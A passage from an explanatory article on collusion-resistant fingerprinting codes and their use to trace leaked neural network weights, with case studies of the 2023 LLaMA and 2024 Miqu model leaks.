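| Škorić and colleagues | 4π² ≈ 39.5 | Proved for large coalitions |
| Blayer and Tassa | about 25 | Proved, with more misses allowed |
| Blayer and Tassa | usually below 8 | Simulations only |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | below 24 | Proved for two or more colluders |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | π²/2 ≈ 4.9 | Proved in the limit of large coalitions |
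| Lower bound | 2 | No code can do better against large coalitions |

The gap between 24 and 4.9 matters for anyone with a few dozen partners. The small constants apply as coalitions grow very large, so a developer worried about three or five colluders cannot use them directly. Laarhoven notes that for small coalitions, drawing the biases from a short list of well-chosen values gives shorter codewords than Tardos's continuous distribution.

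The factor of c² in the code length is unavoidable. Peikert and colleagues proved this for a restricted class of codes with an argument that extends the majority vote. In an example with six recipients, any five may collude. Wherever their copies disagree, they toss a coin weighted by how many of them hold a 1. If the codewords are too short, each of the six possible groups has a fair chance of producing the same leaked string. No recipient belongs to all six groups, so anyone accused might be innocent. Tardos then proved the c² bound more generally, which means the length of his own code is optimal up to a constant factor.

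Yen-Wei Huang and Pierre Moulin found the limit on the constant by treating the problem as a game between the colluders and the developer. In *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), they showed that a large coalition does best by picking one of its members at random for each position and copying that member's symbol. The developer does best with Tardos's distribution of biases. Together, these strategies give a constant of 2. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reported that no practical code had reached this limit, but in 2019 Laarhoven wrote that improved scoring methods had achieved it.

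Some of the best methods score groups of recipients together, because two codewords together can account for a leaked string that neither accounts for alone. Laarhoven says that researchers often dismiss these methods as too slow, and for a streaming service with millions of subscribers they are. But a model developer with forty partners would have to check only 658,008 groups of five, which an ordinary computer can do.

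### Faint noise and correlation

Another line of work marks copies with random noise instead of codewords made of bits. In 1997 Ingemar Cox and colleagues proposed giving each copy of an image its own faint noise pattern, spread over the parts of the image that matter most to a viewer. A developer can mark model weights the same way, by adding a tiny random number to each of v weights, with different numbers for each recipient.

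To trace a leak, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked copy and correlates the difference with each recipient's pattern, multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The sum is large when the patterns match, because the products are mostly positive, and small when they are unrelated, because positive and negative products roughly cancel.

Suppose v = 10,000, and measure scores in units of the mark's strength. A recipient who leaks an unaltered copy scores about 10,000, while an innocent recipient scores around 0, give or take 100. If four recipients average their copies, each one's pattern keeps a quarter of its strength, so each scores about 2,500. Innocent scores also shrink, to within about 50 of 0, because the four patterns partly cancel. The four recipients still score far above the innocent ones, so averaging alone is a rather weak attack.

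Averaging becomes a strong attack if the colluders also add noise. The mark is too faint to harm the copy, so noise of the same strength should not harm it much either. The added noise keeps the spread of innocent scores at about 100, however many copies the colluders average. With 33 colluders, each scores about 300. Among a thousand innocent recipients, one or two would score that high by chance, so the developer can no longer confidently tell colluders from innocent recipients.

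Funda Ergun, Joe Kilian and Ravi Kumar showed in 1999 that this limit is general. In their model, roughly √(v/log v) colluders can defeat any mark of dimension v without knowing how the marking scheme works. The formula gives 33 for v = 10,000 and about 270 for a million, but the result gives only the rate of growth, so the true numbers could be several times larger or smaller. Withstanding twice as many colluders takes a mark a little over four times as large, much as in the Tardos code.

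### Codes from block designs

Giving each recipient a separate noise pattern becomes laborious when there are many recipients, because the developer has to test every pattern in turn. Trappe, Wu and Liu suggested two remedies, one of which is to test recipients in groups. The developer correlates the leaked copy with the sum of a group's patterns and splits the group only if the result looks suspicious. For five colluders among a thousand recipients, this takes on the order of 40 tests.

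The other remedy is to use the same small set of patterns for all recipients. Each pattern represents one bit of a recipient's codeword. The developer adds the pattern to that recipient's copy if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. When two recipients average their copies, a pattern added to both stays at full strength, and a pattern added to one and subtracted from the other cancels out. If the developer reads a 1 only when a pattern is near full strength, a 1 survives only where every colluder's codeword has a 1.

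Trappe and colleagues looked for codewords whose surviving 1s reveal exactly who took part, and they called these anti-collusion codes. In 2003 they built them from balanced block designs, which are collections of equal-sized groups in which every pair of items appears together equally often. The smallest useful example arranges the numbers 1 to 7 in seven groups of three, with each pair in exactly one group:

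{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each group belongs to one recipient, whose codeword has a 0 at the three positions in the group and a 1 everywhere else. The group {1,2,3} gives 0001111 and {1,4,5} gives 0110011, the codewords of recipients A and B in the majority example. If A and B average their copies, the result keeps a 1 only at positions 6 and 7. A and B are the only recipients with a 1 at both positions, so the developer can identify the whole coalition from seven bits.

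In general, a design with groups of k withstands k − 1 colluders, and v positions can serve v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) recipients. Sixteen positions in groups of four are enough for 20 recipients and up to three colluders. For a thousand recipients and five colluders, about 180 positions would be enough, compared with thousands for a Tardos code. Such short codewords make block designs attractive, and Chen and colleagues used them in DeepMarks, which brought recipient fingerprints to neural networks.

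The saving comes from assuming that colluders average their copies. If A and B instead choose one of their two bits at each position where they differ, they can produce 0101011, the majority string from the earlier table. That string agrees with the codewords of A, B and the innocent C in five of seven places each.

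## The first recipient fingerprints in neural network weights

Chen and colleagues took their codewords for DeepMarks from the block designs, but they also needed a way to write a codeword into a network. They adapted a method that Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) had developed for ownership watermarks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. That paper had already suggested that an owner who wants to know where copies go could fine-tune an individual mark into each one.

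### Writing bits through the training loss

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Uchida and colleagues add a second term to it:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_R measures how far the weights w are from encoding the chosen bits, and λ sets how much E_R counts. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight in the marked layer by a secret random number and adds the products. A negative sum means the bit is 0, and any other sum means it is 1. Each bit has its own list of secret numbers, and together the lists form a secret matrix.

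For example, if three weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and the secret numbers are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.15. The sum is negative, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants the bit to be 1, training can change the weights to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.35, which raises the sum to 0.05. In a real layer, training spreads the change over hundreds of weights, so none of them has to change much.

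Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier while training it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, against 8.04% for the unmarked one. When they instead adjusted the weights after training, without regard to the task, the weakest adjustment that stored every bit correctly raised the error to 10.57%.

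All 256 bits survived further training and the pruning of 65% of the marked layer's weights. At 80% pruning, only two bits were wrong. Overwriting the mark with a second 256-bit mark in the same layer flipped 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4% in the largest.

### One direction for each recipient

DeepMarks keeps the extra loss term but aims at exact values instead of signs. The procedure has five steps.

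1. Generate the secrets. The owner draws a random projection matrix X, which turns the marked layer's weights w into a list of v numbers. (As in the earlier method, w is an average over the layer's filters, so reordering the filters does not disturb the reading.) The owner also picks v directions u₁, …, u_v, all of length one and at right angles to each other.
2. Build a fingerprint f_j for recipient j out of these directions.
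3. Embed it. The owner fine-tunes recipient j's copy with the loss L₀ + γ·MSE(f_j − Xw). The MSE, or mean squared error, is small when the projected weights Xw are close to the fingerprint.
4. Read the suspect model. The owner computes Xw from its weights and measures how far the result extends along each direction. This step does not require the original model.
5. Compare the readings with the fingerprints on record.

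The simplest fingerprint is a single direction for each recipient, such as u₁₁ for recipient 11. A copy leaked by recipient 11 scores about 1 on u₁₁ and about 0 on the other recipients' directions. If three recipients average their copies, the averaged copy scores about 1/3 on each of their directions.

Chen and colleagues tried this with 30 recipients and a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With three colluders, a threshold of 0.3 identified all three and no one else. With seven, each colluder's expected score is only 1/7, or about 0.14, which is so close to the randomly scattered scores of innocent recipients that no threshold separated the two groups. The threshold in their example wrongly flagged recipient 30.

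### Thirty-one codewords

To resist larger coalitions, DeepMarks builds each fingerprint from all v directions, adding or subtracting each one according to the recipient's codeword, as in the block-design scheme from the previous section. A bit that all the colluders share therefore stays close to +1 or −1 after averaging. DeepMarks counts only values above 0.85 as 1s, then searches for the recipients whose codewords have exactly those 1s in common.

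A block design provides n = (v² − v)/(k² − k) codewords, where k is the number of 0s in each. For the main experiments Chen and colleagues chose v = 31 and k = 6:

n = (961 − 31)/(36 − 6) = 930/30 = 31

This design resists up to k − 1 = 5 colluders. Each of the 31 codewords has six 0s, and any two codewords share a 0 at exactly one position. Five colluders can therefore share at most five of an innocent recipient's 0s, which leaves at least one position where the innocent recipient has a 0 and all five colluders have a 1. The leaked copy has a 1 there, which rules the innocent recipient out. Six colluders could share all six 0s, leaving no such position.

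The design gives 31 codewords from 31 directions, no more than the single-direction scheme would. At this size, its only benefit is that a 1 shared by every colluder stays at full strength instead of shrinking as more people join. Only larger designs save directions. With v = 91 and the same k, the formula gives 273 codewords from 91 directions.

### What DeepMarks measured

Chen and colleagues tested the 31-recipient code on a small network for MNIST and a larger one for CIFAR-10.

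| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 99.52% | 91.85% |
| After fine-tuning without a fingerprint | 99.66% | 91.99% |
| After fine-tuning with a fingerprint | 99.72% | 92.03% |
| Largest coalition reliably identified | 5 | 5 |
| Pruning rate above which accuracy falls | 95% | 90% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because the extra training improves the model by itself. The marked copies were more accurate by 0.06 and 0.04 percentage points, or six and four images in test sets of 10,000, so the fingerprint did not measurably reduce accuracy. Embedding took 20 passes through the training data, though five worked just as well on MNIST.

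For each coalition size, Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 random groups of colluders who averaged their copies. DeepMarks identified every colluder in groups of up to five, with no false accusations. In larger groups the detection rate fell, eventually settling at 19.35%, or six in 31, the rate that naming six recipients at random would achieve.

The limit of five held after fine-tuning and after pruning 10%, 50% or 99% of the weights. On CIFAR-10 the codeword was still readable after 99.99% of the weights were pruned, which is hard to reconcile with the errors that Uchida and colleagues saw at 80%. The DeepMarks paper does not say which layers lost weights. If the pruning removed the smallest weights across the whole network, the marked layer may have kept most of its own, and a leaker could damage the codeword more by pruning that layer specifically.

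The close agreement between the two datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Once the bits are read correctly, the outcome depends only on the code, and Chen and colleagues describe the colluder test as independent of the network and the data, so simulating 10,000 coalitions mostly confirms the mathematics of block designs.

### Why each colluder scores 1/√c

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) returns to one direction per recipient. Its scheme also includes a black-box mark for models that the owner can only query. The white-box part uses the raw projections without rounding them to 0s and 1s, since rounding adds errors.

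The owner trains recipient j's copy so that its projected weights point along a secret direction s_j. The score r_j is the length of the projected weights along s_j, divided by their total length. It is 1 when the projected weights point exactly along s_j and 0 when they are at right angles to it.

Now suppose c colluders average their copies equally, and that each copy's projected weights have length L and point exactly along its own direction. The average is

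(L/c)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_c)

The averaged fingerprint has length L/c along each colluder's direction. The c directions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras its total length is (L/c) × √c = L/√c. A colluder's score is the first length divided by the second, which is 1/√c. An innocent recipient's expected score is 0, because their direction is at right angles to all the colluders' directions.

| Colluders | Length along each colluder's direction | Total length | Colluder's score | Innocent score |
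|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | L/4 | L/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25 | L/25 | L/5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Equal averaging is the coalition's best way to keep every member's score low, because whoever contributes the most always scores at least 1/√c.

Four colluders score 0.5, compared with the 0.25 that DeepMarks' single directions would give, mostly because the score is divided by the total length. This division raises innocent recipients' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't make colluders easier to identify. Its benefit is a predictable scale, which stays the same if somebody multiplies the whole layer by a constant.

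Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used 1,000 directions, and a vector pointing in a random direction typically scores about 1/√1000, or 0.03, on each of them, so a colluder scoring 0.2 would stand out clearly. If the colluders also add noise that is as strong, after projection, as one copy's mark, four colluders would still score about 0.22 each, but 25 would score only about 0.04 each and be indistinguishable from innocent recipients.

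Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González trained 100 copies of a small MNIST classifier, marked a layer of 73,728 weights in each, and averaged random groups of up to six. They report that the scores could identify every colluder in groups of six, where the formula predicts 0.41. This remained true after fine-tuning and after pruning 80% of the weights, although pruning was especially destructive. The white-box mark reduced accuracy from 97.64% to 97.53%. The paper shows how the scores were distributed but gives no false-accusation rate, and its experiments did not directly test 25 colluders.

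### How far these results reach

A network that recognises handwritten digits is very different from a language model with billions of weights, and neither experiment involved more than 100 recipients. More weights should make room for more marks, but the marks might not survive the changes people make to large models.

The results also depend on how colluders combine their copies. In DeepMarks, the secret projection prevents colluders from choosing bits one at a time, because every weight contributes to every bit, but they can still choose how much each copy contributes. If three of the 31 recipients mix their copies in proportions of 90%, 5% and 5%, the reading will usually have seven 0s: the main contributor's six, plus one where both of the others have a 0. One recipient alone produces six 0s and two produce eleven, so the exact-match search identifies nobody. A developer who looked for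 the closest codeword would still find the main contributor. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González note that taking each weight at random from one of the copies gave similar results to averaging in preliminary tests.

Errors in reading the fingerprint are a more serious weakness. *ZK-Trace* objects that DeepMarks assumes perfect extraction and has no bound on false accusations for coalitions of arbitrary size. In *ZK-Trace*'s own tests, a scheme of the DeepMarks type accused innocent participants. *ZK-Trace* is a competitor, but its objection follows from the code DeepMarks uses. When five recipients collude, a single bit may be all that clears an innocent recipient, who will look like a sixth colluder if that bit is misread.

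Leakers can also attack the mark directly. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a range of ownership watermarks in image classifiers and found none that withstood every attack. Attacks that modified the model removed all of the marks on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The most effective attack, retraining the model for a related task, took a fraction of the time needed to train an unmarked model. There is no obvious reason why a recipient fingerprint embedded in the same way would be harder to remove than these ownership watermarks.

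Researchers have made some progress on marks that survive fine-tuning. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that fine-tuning leaves certain frequency components of a convolutional filter unchanged if the layer's input contains only low frequencies. They use those components for an ownership mark. The method applies only to convolutional filters, which language models rarely use.

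All of these methods also require the suspect model's weights, which the owner may never obtain.

At least two later white-box schemes have results on language models. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* tests a scheme on three models with roughly two to eight billion weights each. The scheme changes entries in the table that converts words into numbers, without retraining, and gives each user 50 secret locations. The owner could read the mark in every unaltered copy. Rounding the weights to four bits lowered the detection rate in only one case, to 84% for the smallest model.

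After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples, about 80% of the locations in the better models still passed the test. If 30 passes out of 50 are enough to accuse a user, the paper calculates that the owner would recognise the right user 99.96% of the time. With 100,000 users, the chance that any wrong user also passes would be 0.007%. Both figures assume that the locations pass or fail independently. The collusion test averaged up to eight copies and tried only the colluders' own keys, so it did not measure how often an innocent user would pass.

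*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a system tested on five models with roughly 7 to 30 billion weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. PPMoE assembles copies much as a streaming service assembles a marked film. The owner trains 64 small weight changes, one for each of four symbols at 16 positions, and adds 16 of them to each licensee's copy, one for each position. The changes are trained in random combinations so that any such selection works together.

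To read a copy's fingerprint, the owner subtracts the original weights and calculates how much of each change is present. In unaltered copies, this value was above 0.999 for changes that belonged in the copy and about 0.0001 for those that didn't. PPMoE identified the right licensee every time, even among 10,000. When coalitions averaged their copies equally, it could identify every member of coalitions of up to eight among 1,000 licensees, but only up to five among 10,000.

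The paper calls the loss of quality negligible, and the marked models kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average. But one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and another's score on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. The fine-tuning test was also mild, at 300 steps of two examples each. A licensee adapting the model for ordinary business use could easily train on a hundred times as much data.

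## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked about a week after Meta started offering them to researchers. They almost certainly had no recipient fingerprints. Meta could probably still have identified the leaker, because the leaker had left a personal download link among the files. The case therefore gives a fair idea of what fingerprints would have added to an ordinary delivery identifier.

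### From an application form to 4chan

Meta offered LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The four models had roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and Meta licensed them for noncommercial research. In *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Cox quotes Meta's promise to grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories.

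Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved a request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address containing a code that the server checks before sending anything. Meta's instructions, in the LLaMA code repository, were to paste this link into a short download script and run it.

The leak came on Friday 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Somebody posted a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of the files from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, and gives the poster's name as "llamanon". It says the post offered the smallest and largest models.

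Somebody then tried to add the torrent to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They submitted a "pull request", a proposed change that anyone can make, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". A second pull request linked to a torrent with an alternate set of weights.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, made the models much easier to get. In *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge* (2023), he says that he started the torrent and saw it would take more than 16 hours. Not wanting to wait, he looked through the files he had already downloaded. One of them contained a working link to Meta's server, and he downloaded the models from there at 220 megabytes a second.

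Presser published a GitHub repository called *llama-dl*, with a script that used the link. Meta disabled the link within about two hours, at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, apparently on 5 March, according to an earlier version of the *llama-dl* page. By 3:58 Presser had uploaded all 235 gigabytes to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and his script worked again. He assumes thousands of people were able to get LLaMA this way.

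### Takedown requests and a letter from two senators

Meta said little about the leak. Its spokesperson told Cox that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how the company had released the models. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. It also said it would not give up open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

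Meta tried to get copies removed. Soon after the leak, GitHub told one user that Meta had requested the removal of a LLaMA repository, and the chief executive of Hugging Face warned people against uploading the weights. On 20 March, a contractor called OpSec Online sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a copyright complaint about Presser's repository, llama-dl. GitHub applied the complaint to llama-dl and other users' copies of it, a total of 403 repositories. Presser's repository held only a script and instructions. GitHub could not remove the weights, which were on other servers and in the torrent.

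On 6 June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). Three of their questions bear directly on tracing:

- How many researchers had Meta approved, and how had it vetted them?
- What technical and administrative safeguards had it used to keep the model from becoming public?
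- What had it done since then to track where LLaMA went, including any takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters?

The first answer would give the number of suspects, and the second would probably show whether Meta had marked the copies. The senators didn't ask whether Meta had identified the leaker.

They wanted replies by 15 June, but no written answer from Meta appears to be public. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter and reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. A week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta wanted to open the next version to commercial users.

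### The link inside the torrent

The link could have got into the torrent through Meta's download script, which has an empty space for the recipient's signed link. The recipient pastes the link in, saves the script and runs it to download the model files into a folder. Someone who later shares the model along with the script also shares the link, unless they delete it first. Presser says that this is what happened, and that the leaker gave away their own "unique download link" by accident.

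When asked whether Meta could find the leaker, Presser said, "I think so." He supposed that Meta's staff generated a link for each approved person and kept a list, which they could search for the link in the torrent.

The torrent contained a working link, since Presser and others downloaded the models with it until Meta disabled it. Meta's instructions also show that recipients got signed links by email after approval. But nobody outside Meta has shown that every recipient's link was different, or that Meta kept a list matching links to names. Both are likely, because a company that approves applicants individually and emails each one a link would normally have such records. Even then, the list would contain only the name and address that each applicant had given.

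Analytics India Magazine claims that the leaker included a "unique identifier code in the leaked model" and that Meta had put it there to catch leakers. The article gives no source. It was probably misdescribing the download link, which was unique, was part of the torrent and could expose the leaker. But the link was in a script that came with the model, and its obvious purpose was to prevent downloads by people without approval. If Meta had also put a unique code in the weights, different recipients would have received different files.

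### Did every recipient get the same weights?

If Meta had marked each copy of LLaMA, the copies would have had different checksums. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked model with the official one and told The Verge that they matched, which is the most direct evidence that the copies were identical. If his official copy came through a different recipient's link, his result rules out a fingerprint in at least those two copies. The Verge didn't report whose link he used, which model sizes he checked, or whether he compared every bit.

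Meta's download script is weaker evidence that all recipients received the same weights. It requests files with the same names for every recipient, which suggests a single shared set. However, for each model, it checks the weights against a list of checksums downloaded through the recipient's personal link. A server that sent each person a marked copy could also have sent a matching list, and the script would have reported no errors.

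Presser's check has a similar problem. After he downloaded the files from Meta, his torrent program recognised them as complete and began sharing them, which showed that they were identical to the files in the torrent. But he had used the leaker's link, so even if Meta had marked copies differently for each recipient, he would have received the same copy as the leaker.

Software that other people built on LLaMA provides better evidence. On 23 March, *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now" (#429)* (Walter and Rusnak, 2023) added checksums for the 15 original weight files to llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. The instructions told users to check their own files against the list before reporting a problem. A researcher's specially marked copy would have failed this check, but many users would have passed whether or not researchers' copies were marked, because they had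 all downloaded the same leaked files. The instructions directed people who needed the model to a pull request on Meta's GitHub page, apparently the one with the torrent.

Several groups also fine-tuned LLaMA into chatbots. They couldn't freely publish Meta's weights, so some published only the difference between their model and the original, which users had to combine with their own copy of LLaMA. One method compares the two models bit by bit. Suppose four bits of LLaMA are 0110 and the corresponding bits of the chatbot are 1100. The group publishes 1010, which has a 1 wherever the two differ, and users flip those bits in their copy of LLaMA to get the chatbot. If a fingerprint had changed a recipient's copy to 0111, the recipient would get 1101 instead, and the finished file would have the wrong checksum.

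OpenAssistant's developers distributed their chatbot as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights and published one set of checksums for everybody. A commenter in *Use BLAKE3 instead of MD5, which is broken* explained that users needed the checksums only to confirm that they had followed the steps correctly. Vicuna, another chatbot, was also distributed as a set of differences, and in *Hashes for final Vicuna weights* a user called georeactor asked its developers for checksums to make the same check. If Meta had marked every copy, approved researchers would have kept getting checksum failures that users of the leaked copy never saw, and somebody would probably have worked out why.

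Together, these facts make individual marks very unlikely. Meta could still have marked a handful of copies to trap particular recipients, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Naming the source

If Presser is right about Meta's records, Meta would have learned little from a fingerprint that it couldn't already find out. But Meta was lucky that the leaker didn't remove the link, which would have taken deleting one line of a script. Without the link, anyone who had downloaded the models by 3 March could have been the source.

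The table compares the link with a fingerprint that Meta might have put in each recipient's weights.

| What happens to the files | What Meta learns from the link | What Meta learns from a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| The leaker posts them with the link, as in 2023 | The recipient, if Meta kept a list | The recipient |
| The leaker deletes the link first | Nothing | The recipient |
| Somebody downloads through the leaked link and reposts only the weights | Nothing | The original recipient, but not who reposted them |
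| Somebody rounds the weights to save memory | Nothing | The recipient, if the mark survives |

The fingerprint could have been very simple. The weights in the torrent matched the official ones, so the leaker hadn't tried to disguise them. Meta could have changed a different bit in each recipient's copy, kept a list of the resulting checksums and looked up the leaked one. To trace the altered versions that soon followed, Meta would have needed a fingerprint that survived changes to the weights. By 5 March, one user was already running the largest model with its weights rounded to eight bits.

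A fingerprint might also have shown whether more than one recipient leaked the weights. The second pull request offered an alternate set of weights. Because the copies were unmarked, nobody can tell whether this set came from another recipient or was a converted version of the first.

The third row of the table describes what Presser's followers did. An automatic marking system would have had to choose each copy's mark based on the download link, because the server had nothing else to identify the recipient. Everyone who used the leaked link would have received a copy with the leaker's mark, even though it came straight from Meta. Everyone who downloaded from Presser's mirror would have received the same mark. If a scammer's chatbot had turned up a year later with that fingerprint, Meta could have traced the model to the original leak but would have learned nothing about the scammer.

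That is harmless as long as investigators know the link was public. It would be more serious if the recipient had shared the link privately with a colleague who then posted the model. In that case, only Meta's server logs might have pointed to the colleague, since they could show which network addresses had used the link before 3 March.

### Suing or punishing the leaker

No lawsuit, criminal charge or accusation by name against the leaker is publicly known. Nobody has publicly established what kind of organisation the leaker belonged to, whereas in the Miqu case there is a reported answer. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, since Meta was sending links to outside researchers, but he was guessing.

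Meta's notice of 20 March asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against an account holder. This was Presser, who had published his script under a well-known user name and signed the page with his real name, so Meta needed no tracing to find him.

Meta could probably have identified the leaker, but it took no public action. It may have acted privately, for example by refusing the person access to later models or by contacting their employer. It may also have found that the name on the form was false, or decided that a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble. Presser thought Meta would damage its reputation among AI researchers if it pursued people for downloading and using a model it advertised as open source. Suing a researcher for leaking it would have been awkward too. The law was also less clear than in Carmine Caridi's case, because courts had not settled whether copyright protects model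 weights.

A fingerprint would not have helped with most of these problems, and it would not have been much stronger evidence than the link. An accused recipient could claim that somebody else had put their link in the torrent to frame them. A fingerprint would not have refuted this, because anyone who had the link while it worked could also have downloaded the recipient's fingerprinted copy. The fingerprint would have been valuable in court mainly if the leaker had removed the link.

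### Deterring the leak

A fingerprint might have made more difference before the leak. Recipients knew that Meta had emailed them a personal link, but anyone planning to leak the model could delete the link and feel safe. If Meta had announced that each copy also contained a hidden mark, potential leakers couldn't have been confident of removing it, and some would presumably have been put off.

We can only guess whether this leaker would have been one of them, because nobody knows the leaker's identity or motive. The accident with the link suggests that the leaker hadn't thought much about being traced, and an announcement might have made them think about it. But a warning works only if recipients expect consequences, and none were visible in 2023. It also has little effect on anyone who applied under a false name. The senators described the protections around LLaMA's release as "seemingly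 minimal", though they were still asking Meta how it had vetted applicants.

Marks could also have helped the recipients who kept their promise. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies like Meta and the academics they share research with. A company that can trace a leaked copy can exclude its recipient and keep sharing models with the others.

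### Stopping the spread

Once the torrent was public, a fingerprint could not have stopped it. Meta could disable the link because it depended on Meta's server, but Presser had a replacement running 75 minutes later. People who had already downloaded the torrent could keep sharing it without a server. Meta also didn't need to identify the leaker before requesting takedowns, since it only had to show that the model was its own.

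Tracing might have helped briefly at the start, when the leaker may have been the only person in the torrent with a complete copy. If they had gone offline before anybody else finished downloading, the leak might have stalled. Meta would have had to find the torrent, read the mark, contact the recipient and persuade them to stop within hours. By 4 March, according to Presser, the torrent was running at about 11 megabytes a second, fast enough to download all four models in six hours.

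For later models such as Llama 3.1, Meta sends links that expire after 24 hours or five downloads. Under those limits, the link that Presser found would probably have expired before he got to it, so people would have had to rely on the slower torrent.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop, for its article *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Programs like llama.cpp soon made the models easier for ordinary users to run. In September 2026 a Hugging Face page called *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* still offered the largest of the four models in several formats. Its licence notice contains a request that people use the files only if Meta has approved their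 application.

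## The Miqu leak of January 2024

Almost eleven months after LLaMA leaked, a model from Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it and that the leaked copy was "watermarked". He did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it had helped the company find the source.

### Guessing whose model it was

According to VentureBeat, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January 2024. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan. Miqu Dev said almost nothing about the model except that it used Mistral's prompt format, the layout for giving a user's message to a model.

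The name was another clue. According to Second State (2024), which makes software for running models, "mi" might stand for Mistral and "qu" for quantised, while "70b" meant 70 billion weights. The model was also surprisingly good. One tester found that it scored just below Mistral Medium, which was available only through Mistral's online service, on a test of conversation. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some people wondered whether Mistral itself had leaked the model, because the company had released an earlier one as a torrent.

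These clues pointed to Mistral, but not to a particular customer.

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". Training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

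Second State says that many people took this as a subtle confirmation that Miqu was Mistral Medium. Mensch had not said so.

### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch also replied on the model's Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution" rather than asking for the model's removal. Users were delighted, and many asked him to release the original, unquantised weights.

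In a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open-source AI. One person promised in reply to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another said they were sharing it by torrent.

Mistral did not name the customer or the employee, and no lawsuit, dismissal or cancelled contract is publicly known. Mistral kept sending weights to customers after the leak. In a later interview, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that some customers received the weights of its commercial models and could modify them. A fingerprint in those copies would have to survive the customers' modifications.

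The leaked model spread in many altered forms. A user called 152334H converted a five-bit version back to 16 bits, which made it easier to fine-tune and merge but could not recover the precision lost to rounding. Hugging Face lists 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merged models and 14 further quantised versions descended from this conversion, even though 152334H had attached a licence that forbids merging without permission.

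Another user, wolfram, made a larger model by stacking three overlapping runs of 40 layers each from Miqu's 80. The model's page, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, still offered it for download in August 2026, with a joking disclaimer that nobody should use it because it contained leaked weights.

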